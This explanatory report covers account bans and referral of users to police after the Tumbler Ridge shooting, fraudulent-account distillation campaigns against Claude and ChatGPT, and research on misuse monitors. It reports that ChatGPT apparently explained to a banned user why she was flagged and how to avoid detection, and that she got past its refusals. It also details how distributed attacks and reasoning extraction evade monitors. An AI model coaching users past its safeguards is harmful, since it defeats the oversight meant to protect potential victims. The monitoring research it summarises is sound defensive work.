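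O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described the case in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to the letter, an automated system detected the first account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

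According to Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, OpenAI's automated system had flagged extensive activity describing gun violence scenarios, and a group of worried employees debated whether to notify the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for doing so.

The user first killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at her home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school, the Canadian news channel CP24 reported. According to the news agency AP, she had a history of police contact over her mental health, and her motive remained unclear.

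OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Once the police had released the attacker's name, the company found her second account and reported it to them too. OpenAI already had a system for recognizing people who tried to open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violent activity, but it had failed to detect her.

### OpenAI's commitments

O'Leary promised changes to referral and detection. OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means or timing. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families.

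The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police and to refer users in distress to local help. It said it would improve its detection of returning violators, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

OpenAI had started revising its referral criteria "several months" before the letter, so the revision may have begun before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had re-reviewed accounts it banned under the old criteria. Reviewing past bans for violence each time the criteria change would take far less work than reviewing new conversations from hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI would have to keep banned users' conversations, which reduces their privacy, but in this case the review might have given the company a second chance to call the police.

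### Lawsuits and government action

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Eby replied that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Families of victims filed seven lawsuits in California, and students and teachers who witnessed the shooting filed another 30 in September. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026), the new plaintiffs want damages, measures to prevent future attacks and all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police. The government of British Columbia has also sued.

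The plaintiffs treat the ban as evidence against OpenAI, since the company had taken the conversations seriously enough to close the account. They allege that OpenAI knew she was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The allegation goes well beyond OpenAI's version of events, in which reviewers saw a violation but no imminent plan.

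OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument does not address whether OpenAI was negligent.

On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the user's conversations with ChatGPT to be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions. Passages about weapons and explosives will be withheld. OpenAI had argued for keeping all the logs sealed, partly on privacy grounds. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge found that OpenAI had given no compelling reason for doing so. She also wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health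 problems. The suits therefore concern the chatbot's answers as well as the ban and the silence that followed it.

Canada's federal government called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa within two weeks of the attack, and Solomon said "all options are on the table" for regulation. Eby argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and asked for a single national minimum. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief addressed to two federal ministers, Owen and Hayes used the case to argue that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under its planned online harms law.

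British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### How she used the second account

The journalist Mark Follman gave the first public description of the second account in September 2026, in a Mother Jones article about both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarizes his findings. The user told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged it and reportedly advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. It refused some of her later requests, but she got around those refusals. Her last exchanges, on the day of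 the attack, were about the timing of school shootings.

Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and talked to several people who knew about the matter. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that his article did not disclose its sources. The release of the logs should let others check much of his reporting. Follman's main question is whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, what anyone did about it. The logs may not show this, and OpenAI declined to answer his questions.

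If Follman's account is right, explaining the penalty did harm here, because the user apparently learned from ChatGPT what the detectors had caught and used that to keep going. A company can limit what its official notices reveal, but it also has to stop its model from telling banned users what the notices leave out.

### Why a ban can leave nobody watching

OpenAI banned this user, decided not to refer her to the police, and failed to recognize her when she came back with a second account. Critics have focused on the decision not to refer her, but the three depend on one another.

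OpenAI had good reason to ban someone who kept describing gun violence, and further warnings would have been a strange response to a possible killer. But a ban only restricts access to the service, and access to a chatbot is a small part of what makes such a person dangerous. She still had her intentions and could still use other websites and other companies' models.

The June 2025 ban also meant that OpenAI could get no more evidence from the account whose conversations had worried its staff. She was still talking to ChatGPT, but on a second account with no flags or history, where a reviewer would have had to judge each alarming message without knowing about the earlier ones.

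The referral threshold widened this gap. A company that bans people at the first serious sign, but calls the police only when an attack looks imminent, will seldom see signs that an attack is imminent, because it has already closed the account where they would have appeared. In this case, the attack came eight months after the ban.

A ban is probably still better than leaving the account open, making the model refuse more, and having people read the conversations. That alternative would mean knowingly serving someone the company considers dangerous and watching them without their knowledge, and a single failed refusal could contribute to a killing. But the company stops watching the user once it bans them, so it should then decide whether someone else needs to know about them.

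### Recognizing a person who comes back

OpenAI hasn't explained how its system for catching returning users works or why it failed. O'Leary described it as looking for people who lose an account and then try to create another. If it checks mainly at sign-up, someone who gets past that check could go unnoticed for as long as the new account lasts.

OpenAI found the second account after learning the user's name, so the account presumably contained some identifying information. Finding it earlier could still have been difficult, because looking up one known person is much simpler than comparing every new account with every banned one. Loose matching criteria would also flag relatives, housemates and people who share a name. One person with one new account also leaves fewer traces than an organized group running dozens.

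This is why it makes sense to give priority to the most dangerous users. If OpenAI compares new accounts only with those it banned for violence, the list is far shorter, and human reviewers can check uncertain matches. They could not do that if the list included everyone OpenAI had ever banned for spam.

If she really told ChatGPT about the ban, OpenAI might also have found the second account by searching conversations for such statements, without matching names or devices. Many innocent people mention a banned account, often one on a game or social network, so such a remark would justify a closer look but not a penalty.

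Nobody can say whether recognizing her would have changed the outcome. If OpenAI had closed the second account, she could have opened a third or gone to another company. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack. Recognizing her might have mattered more because reviewers could have read both accounts together, seen that she had carried on after a ban, and reconsidered whether to call the police. But they might have made the same decision under the June 2025 criteria, depending on what she had written by then.

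### When to tell the police

Referral to the police is a step beyond a ban. It applies to the person instead of the account, so a police file remains even if someone registers with another email address or switches to another company's chatbot.

Police can also visit the user, talk to the family, find out whether there are weapons in the house and bring in mental health services, none of which OpenAI can do. They can combine the report with what they already know. In Tumbler Ridge they already knew of the user, so a referral in June 2025 would have added to an existing history. That history might have led officers to take the referral more seriously, but the referral might also have changed nothing, since their earlier contacts with her had not prevented the attack.

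One argument against wider referral is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and O'Leary wrote that the vast majority of users use OpenAI's tools responsibly. A referral gives the police a person's identity and private conversations based on a company's judgement. Therapists in many places have a duty to warn about dangerous patients, but a therapist has met the patient and can ask follow-up questions. A reviewer usually has only a transcript, which may come from a novelist, a frightened student or someone who is joking.

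Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms, because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a serious attack and talk about it.

| | Narrow criteria | Wider criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred, out of 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless people referred | 250 | 5,000 |
| Share of referrals that are real threats | About 1 in 14 | About 1 in 126 |

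The wider criteria wrongly refer only one harmless user in 100,000, but they add about 240 false alarms for every additional real threat they find. Whether that is worth it depends largely on how the police respond. If an officer with some mental health training phones or visits, the chance to prevent a massacre may justify 240 unnecessary calls or visits. A false alarm does much more harm if armed police turn up at the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story, and it could do even more in countries where the police persecute people. Too many weak referrals could also cause police to overlook the strong ones.

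Wider referral to police would also do harm that is hard to measure. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling a person, and the chatbot may be able to point them to help. If users expect a call from the police, some will keep quiet and leave no record of those thoughts. A few of them might have been talked out of violence, so wider referral could even lead to deaths that aren't included in any count of successful referrals.

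A reasonable compromise would be to have a person review the case again when someone returns after a ban for violence, with a lower threshold for referral than the first time. This would apply to far fewer people than lowering the threshold for everyone. Returning wouldn't prove that someone is dangerous, since a wrongly banned novelist or a student who needs ChatGPT for homework might also come back. The approach also depends on recognizing the return, which failed here.

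The lawsuits could lead companies to refer more people. If courts decide that a company that reviews and bans a violent user also takes on a duty to warn, the legally safest course may be to report every doubtful case. A company might instead avoid liability by looking less closely, unless the law requires it to monitor. A national standard of the kind Eby wants could prevent both responses if it specified what companies must look for as well as what they must report.

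This case alone is a poor guide to where such a standard should set the threshold. It became known because it ended in killings, and almost any warning sign looks decisive afterwards. O'Leary said OpenAI would now refer the account, so the new criteria fit this user. But she did not say how many harmless people they would also cover, how many others OpenAI had banned for similar conversations, or what happened to those users. Regulators could ask for that information, and police could record how many referrals involved a real threat.

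## Networks of fraudulent accounts on Claude and ChatGPT

The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned with one extra account, while companies that copy AI models have allegedly used thousands at once. Such a network has to keep replacing banned accounts, and the service can make this more expensive by catching accounts sooner or by making new ones harder to get.

### Anthropic's report on three AI companies

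Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers business customers a tool for it, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service. It attributed to them over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million exchanges from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek.

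Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote that the replacements appeared within hours, but Anthropic gave no timing.

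Many of the prompts looked harmless. One type asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. It was recognizable as misuse only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A strike system that judged each account separately would have found little to punish. Even if it had found violations, a series of warnings would have helped the network by keeping each account open a little longer.

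Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, and it used the report to argue for export controls on chips, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

Other American companies have described similar activity. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that same month, and that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. A White House memo in April also alleged "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, though the government may have got much of its information from the companies.

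None of the three accused companies seems to have answered Anthropic publicly. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in September, after American security agencies accused six Chinese companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The wide use of distillation has no bearing on whether these companies used fraudulent accounts.

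### Four prompts per user

In July 2026, OpenAI faced a campaign that made far fewer requests per user. The operators wanted the model's internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls protected reasoning. Users normally see only a summary. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts of this kind from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

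The campaign moved too fast for any penalty imposed only after several violations. It would have ended before the deadline of a seven-day warning, like the one OpenAI gives API customers in biology.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of it was connected. Johnson pointed out that OpenAI gave no evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI declined to add anything "for security reasons". It banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the bug that the operators had exploited.

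### What each exchange costs

Sixteen million exchanges from 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, but the companies differed widely. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, while the other two companies' accounts averaged around 560.

An account that costs P and provides n exchanges before the service closes it adds P/n to the cost of each exchange. Anthropic did not publish what the accounts cost. *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'* (최, 2026), a Korean article on usage limits, gives the US price of both ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro as $20 a month. The table uses that price and two lower, invented ones.

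| Price of an account | Closed after 670 exchanges | Closed after 67 | Closed after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.15 cents per exchange | 1.5 cents | 25 cents |
| $5 | 0.75 cents | 7.5 cents | $1.25 |
| $20 | 3 cents | 30 cents | $5 |

If each account cost $20 and lasted for 670 exchanges, 16 million exchanges would cost about $480,000, which a company that trains large models can easily afford. The total would be $4.8 million if accounts lasted for 67 exchanges, and $80 million if they lasted for four. In that last case, each answer would cost $5, and many would probably not be worth buying.

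Catching accounts ten times sooner has the same effect as making them ten times as expensive. Earlier detection is usually better for honest customers, because they would all have to pay the higher price. But a service that acts after four exchanges has very little evidence and will ban more newcomers by mistake. A service can also limit how much any new account may do, which reduces n without accusing anybody.

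The cost to a distiller may be lower than in the table, because a reseller can spread the price of an account over its other customers. But API customers pay for their usage, which adds to the cost. The figure of 670 is an average across the accounts that Anthropic found, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical account survived.

### Why one actor can pass as many

A company could stop such a network at once if it could tell that thousands of accounts belonged to the same actor. The computer scientist John Douceur explained why this is hard to detect in *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that gave Sybil accounts their name. If computers know one another only through the messages they exchange, one computer can send messages under many names, and the others have no direct way to notice.

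One way to test whether each name has resources of its own is to set a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant's computer, so somebody with 100 times that computing power can pass as 100 participants.

Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the same computer can solve one puzzle after another and support any number of names. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because once an actor controls enough members, those members can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

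An AI company is the central authority for its own accounts, which puts it in a better position than the computers Douceur describes. But it too sees only messages, so it has to rely on banks, phone companies or governments to tell people apart, or make every account use up something scarce.

The operator of a network must pay a monthly fee on every account at once, so 20,000 subscriptions at $20 each would cost $400,000 a month. A one-off check of a card or phone number is much weaker unless the service records which ones have already been used, because the operator can reuse the same one for many accounts.

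### The market for Twitter accounts

Some historical evidence shows what happens when a service tries to make accounts scarce. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas, Damon McCoy and colleagues followed 27 merchants who sold fraudulent Twitter accounts in bulk. Over ten months, the researchers bought more than 120,000 accounts at a median price of about 4 cents and used them to train a classifier, which found several million more from the same merchants. With Twitter's help, they disabled 95% of the accounts the classifier found.

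At first, the mass ban left few working accounts for sale. When the researchers placed new orders immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts they received didn't work, and one shop announced that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the share of newly bought accounts that didn't work had fallen to 54%. At the earlier median price, a buyer who got no replacements would have paid about 40 cents per working account just after the ban and about 9 cents two weeks later.

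Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require making registration more expensive and catching abuse at sign-up. They did not test a price increase on Twitter, but *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a 2014 study that Thomas also led, shows that a check raises the price of an account only while the service keeps closing the cheap ways around it. Merchants found cheaper ways to pass Google's phone check, and the price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30–40%. The fall lasted until Google penalized verifications from the phone carriers that abusers used most.

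### Closing whole networks, and making answers less useful

OpenAI now carries out mass bans continually. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on a paper that OpenAI published in November, says the company closes entire account networks, banning thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. Repeating the bans gives sellers less time to rebuild their stock than Twitter's single sweep did. But closing whole networks means an account can be banned for its links to others, so someone who did nothing can lose access because of a mistaken link.

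The November paper also describes a defence that doesn't depend on identifying users. OpenAI changed its models and its API to make protected reasoning harder to extract. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞, gives results from OpenAI's own tests, which used AI models as the attackers. The average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

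If real attempts succeed as often as those in the tests, and a $20 account still lasts for 670 attempts, a piece of reasoning would have cost about 5.5 cents before the change and about $15 after it. OpenAI would have to charge about $5,400 per account to have the same effect through price alone. Human attackers may find methods that the AI attackers missed, so the true difference could be much smaller.

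Even when the reasoning is hidden, the ordinary answers are still useful to a distiller. 新智元 describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of one model, one on full reasoning and the other on the summaries and answers that users see. The copy trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. After some further training, it stayed ahead when both copies had the largest computing budget but fell slightly behind on small budgets.

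### Card and device limits

Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts can share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. The report also covers users' complaints about account closures that month. *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), a commentary by the German IT firm ctsd, adds that logging out of one account doesn't make room for another, and that OpenAI has not published the thresholds.

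These limits should stop people from running several cheap subscriptions on one laptop. They also make a large network use more cards and devices, which raises the cost of each account. They are less useful against a lone banned user, who may need only one more account, and they don't cover free accounts.

Some of the people affected will be honest. ctsd gives the examples of small schools and advertising agencies that pay for several employees' accounts with one card. OpenAI tells people to sign up for their own accounts instead of sharing one, so five relatives who do so on the same computer might reach the device limit. Since the thresholds are secret, they can't find out the limit in advance.

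Device fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its technical characteristics, reduces users' privacy. ctsd notes that OpenAI needs a legal justification for it under European data protection law, and suspects that OpenAI's real motive is to push customers towards more expensive plans. The limits could both catch misuse and sell business subscriptions, but the best threshold for one may not be the best for the other.

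OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on 20 November require companies to get its approval before passing on access to its models, 机器之心 reported. The rule makes it easier to justify closing an unapproved reseller's accounts, though OpenAI still has to find those accounts.

### Phone numbers and identity documents

A phone check takes an honest user a few seconds and deters many impulsive people. It also shuts out people who share a number or have none of their own. In countries where buyers must register SIM cards, it ties the account to a legal identity that the authorities can look up. The Google study suggests that phone checks do much less against organized sellers, who look for the cheapest numbers.

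Anthropic introduced identity checks for some users in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says that users may have to show a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and possibly take a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in a few cases, such as when users want access to certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks.

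Document checks probably work best against a person acting alone, because most people have only one or two suitable documents and one face. The Tumbler Ridge user would have had trouble returning if OpenAI had required a document and compared it with those of banned users. Without that comparison, an identity check shows only that an applicant is a real person. Anthropic does not explain on its page whether it compares applicants with people it has banned.

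A well-funded organization can pay real people to pass the identity checks. Doing this for 20,000 accounts is still expensive, and any of those people could expose the network. But Anthropic checks only some users, so a network needs documents only for the accounts Anthropic selects.

Anthropic's identity check excludes anyone without a valid physical document. Anthropic doesn't accept digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs or student cards, so a recent refugee could fail the check while a well-funded impostor passes. People who fail can try again or contact Anthropic.

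Identity checks also intrude on privacy more than any other measure now in use. Persona, an outside company, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and says it does not train models on them or share them for marketing. It may have to hand data over in response to a valid legal demand. In an earlier version of its page on the checks, Anthropic told users that Persona was bound to delete the data within set limits. Anthropic has since removed the mention of deletion, but still says that it decides how long the data is kept.

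Some users already distrust the arrangement. The chat service Discord tested age checks through Persona and then dropped them, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A user with a sensitive question about their health or government may prefer not to ask it on an account linked to their passport, even if nobody misuses the data.

### Shared signals between companies

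A network that loses its accounts at one company can use the same methods at another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have therefore begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Claw Times, which cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud providers and the authorities, and it used other companies' observations to confirm who was behind some of the campaigns.

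This works better against large operations, which reuse equipment and prompts, than against a single returning user. The companies also share only some information, partly because they are unsure what competition law lets them exchange, according to The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*.

The effect on honest users depends on what the companies share. A description of a suspicious pattern of prompts reveals little about anybody. A list of banned people's cards or phone numbers would let companies follow individuals from one service to the next, and one company's mistake could then lock an innocent person out of all the services. If companies share such lists, the receiving company should treat a match as a reason to review the account, not as a strike.

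### Proving that someone is a distinct person

*Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposed a scheme close to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person one digital credential. Each service would receive a different anonymous code for that person, and that code would stay the same. If a service banned the code, the person couldn't get a new one from the same issuer.

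Under the scheme, the price of an account would become whatever a real person demanded for giving up their own access to the service. Somebody who uses Claude at work might want thousands of dollars, while somebody who has never heard of it might accept very little. Networks would probably buy credentials from the poorest people, who would then be banned from a service they might need later.

People must still give up some privacy, because the issuer has to make sure that nobody enrols twice. It can check official documents, which excludes people who have none, or use biometrics. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to temporarily stop collecting such data there. If a service accepts credentials from several issuers to include more people, each person can have several accounts again.

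Anonymity would also be a drawback in cases like Tumbler Ridge. With the credential, OpenAI could have recognized the banned user as soon as she opened a second account, but the company would not have learned a name to pass on to the police. A wrongful ban would do more harm too, because the innocent person could not open a new account.

### Moving to another model

All these checks protect only the services that use them, so a group that uses several AI models loses only one of its tools when ChatGPT bans it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that malicious operators increasingly seemed to use several models. One operation, probably of Russian origin, returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' models.

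A banned user can also download a model and run it on their own computer, where no company can suspend their account or read their requests. Johnson notes that Moonshot's Kimi is one of several Chinese models that perform well enough for many users and are free or low-cost. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. If so, a network that evades bans long enough can improve the models that other banned users turn to.

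Banned users can switch to downloadable models, but the best of these need expensive hardware and may still fail at a task that a leading commercial model can do. A ban from Claude or ChatGPT therefore matters most to someone who needs abilities that no downloadable model has yet. It hardly affects someone who wants a batch of abusive messages.

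## Tests of monitors for misuse spread across sessions

A strike system counts violations, so an account never gets its first strike if each request looks harmless on its own. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues from Anthropic's safeguards research group, uses this example to show what a classifier misses when it scores one interaction at a time.

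Stateful monitoring judges a request together with earlier ones. The simplest version adds up an account's past flags, much as OpenAI's account-level checks did. That doesn't help with a click farm, which may never produce a flag. To find a click farm, a service has to keep some record of requests that looked innocent and work out which belong together.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's method of analysing summaries of an account's conversations works because hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt. An interaction can be as long as a book, but a summary of what the user wanted and what happened takes only a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process). A model then uses these summaries to write a report, usually on a single user, that describes the account's activity, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions.

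A human reviewer first reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. If the review confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user. The random sample is a sensible precaution because a model set to look for harm may pick out an account's worst interactions.

Anthropic's staff compared individual summaries with the original interactions, and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues gave no figures for how many misusers the system finds or how many innocent users it sends to a reviewer. They reported that it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. Anthropic has since also used the method to look for harmful cyber activity.

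Another Anthropic tool, Clio, analyzes conversations from many users. It removes personal details, groups similar conversations and gives each group a title, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024). A group titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" would get an analyst's attention. Anthropic can use these anonymous groups to spot a new kind of misuse, but not to justify a strike, because a strike must be against a particular account.

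### Limits on keeping conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Some business customers instead have zero data retention, so OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. Its older safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

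Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention, so it can still count flags toward strikes. But it can't reread the flagged conversations, or find a pattern that no single flag captured.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be retained for 30 days, even for organizations that had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

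Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept, and both companies have since designed ways to analyse stored conversations without their own staff reading them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, describes a system that can leave conversations in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of these conversations and sends flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

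Sending flags to the customer makes sense if the misuser is an employee or someone using an employee's stolen password. It would do little if the customer itself were organizing the misuse. Under its system, OpenAI may have to choose a sanction without reading the conversation, though the customer can share the text to contest the decision.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, for particular models, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. This is a kind of intermediate sanction, because the customer keeps access but loses some privacy.

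If conversations are kept for only 30 days, monitors may miss a pattern that takes several months to emerge. And if strikes stay on an account after the conversations behind them are deleted, a reviewer deciding on a ban may find three strikes but be able to check only the latest. Keeping flagged conversations for longer lets the reviewer check older strikes, but doesn't solve the problem of missed patterns.

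### Remembering one account's most suspicious requests

AI companies publish little about how accurate their monitors are, so most of the available figures come from academic tests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on harmful tasks made up of requests that each look harmless on their own. From 4,800 candidate questions, they kept those that well-protected models refused and weaker models couldn't answer, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. Monitors had to distinguish pieces of these questions from pieces of similar questions that leading models answer.

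Llama Guard, a widely used filter that checked one request at a time, had an AUC of 0.60, little better than chance (0.5). Training it on a fifth of the material raised the AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then gave the monitor a memory. It kept the requests that the trained filter had scored as most suspicious, up to 30 from each user's history of 10 to 400. A second model read these together and judged the user. The researchers had first tried keeping only the most recent requests, but that worked badly when most of a misuser's requests were harmless.

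With the memory, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 when the second model was small, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was larger. Even an AUC of 0.86 is weak support for a penalty. If the scores of misusers and ordinary users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUC would catch only about a fifth of misusers when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary users. Brown and colleagues also found that false alarms rose for every monitor when only a small share of a misuser's requests were harmful.

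The "ordinary" requests in the test also came from questions on sensitive science, which probably made it harder than real monitoring, where most users ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. However, the test was easier in another respect, because it assumed the service could trace all of a person's requests to one stable account.

### Grouping requests across accounts

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups requests by content, whichever account they come from, so it does not assume that an attacker uses only one account.

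An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It adds the embedding to the nearest cluster of earlier ones, or starts a new cluster if none is close. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious material from other sessions, a second model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to allow the request. Few requests reach the second model, so the system adds hardly any delay for about 99% of traffic.

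The researchers tested the monitor on simulated hacking campaigns, each spread over several accounts and mixed with ordinary conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
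| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100, stricter setting | One conversation at a time | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100, stricter setting | Across accounts | 85% | 4.3% |

Grouping has the clearest advantage in the last two rows, where it roughly halved the number of wrongly refused conversations for the same detection rate. But misuse is probably much rarer on a real service than one conversation in a hundred, and the researchers found that the advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. A service that wrongly refused 1.5% of 10 million daily conversations would also produce 150,000 false alarms a day, far too many for people to review.

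Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, which helped the researchers improve it. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. It also turned out to catch repeated attempts to talk the model out of a refusal, because people reused similar prompts under different user names. Banned Wikipedia editors who came back under new names gave themselves away in a similar way.

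### TwinGate: monitoring without account data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, went further and assumed that the service has no reliable information about who sent a request. Their system computes two embeddings for each request, the first of which represents its plain meaning. If the request nearly matches an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision, so that it doesn't start blocking a harmless question just because many people ask it.

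The second embedding comes from a model trained to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if they seem unrelated, and to keep ordinary requests away from them. TwinGate blocks a new request if this embedding places it close enough to any earlier one.

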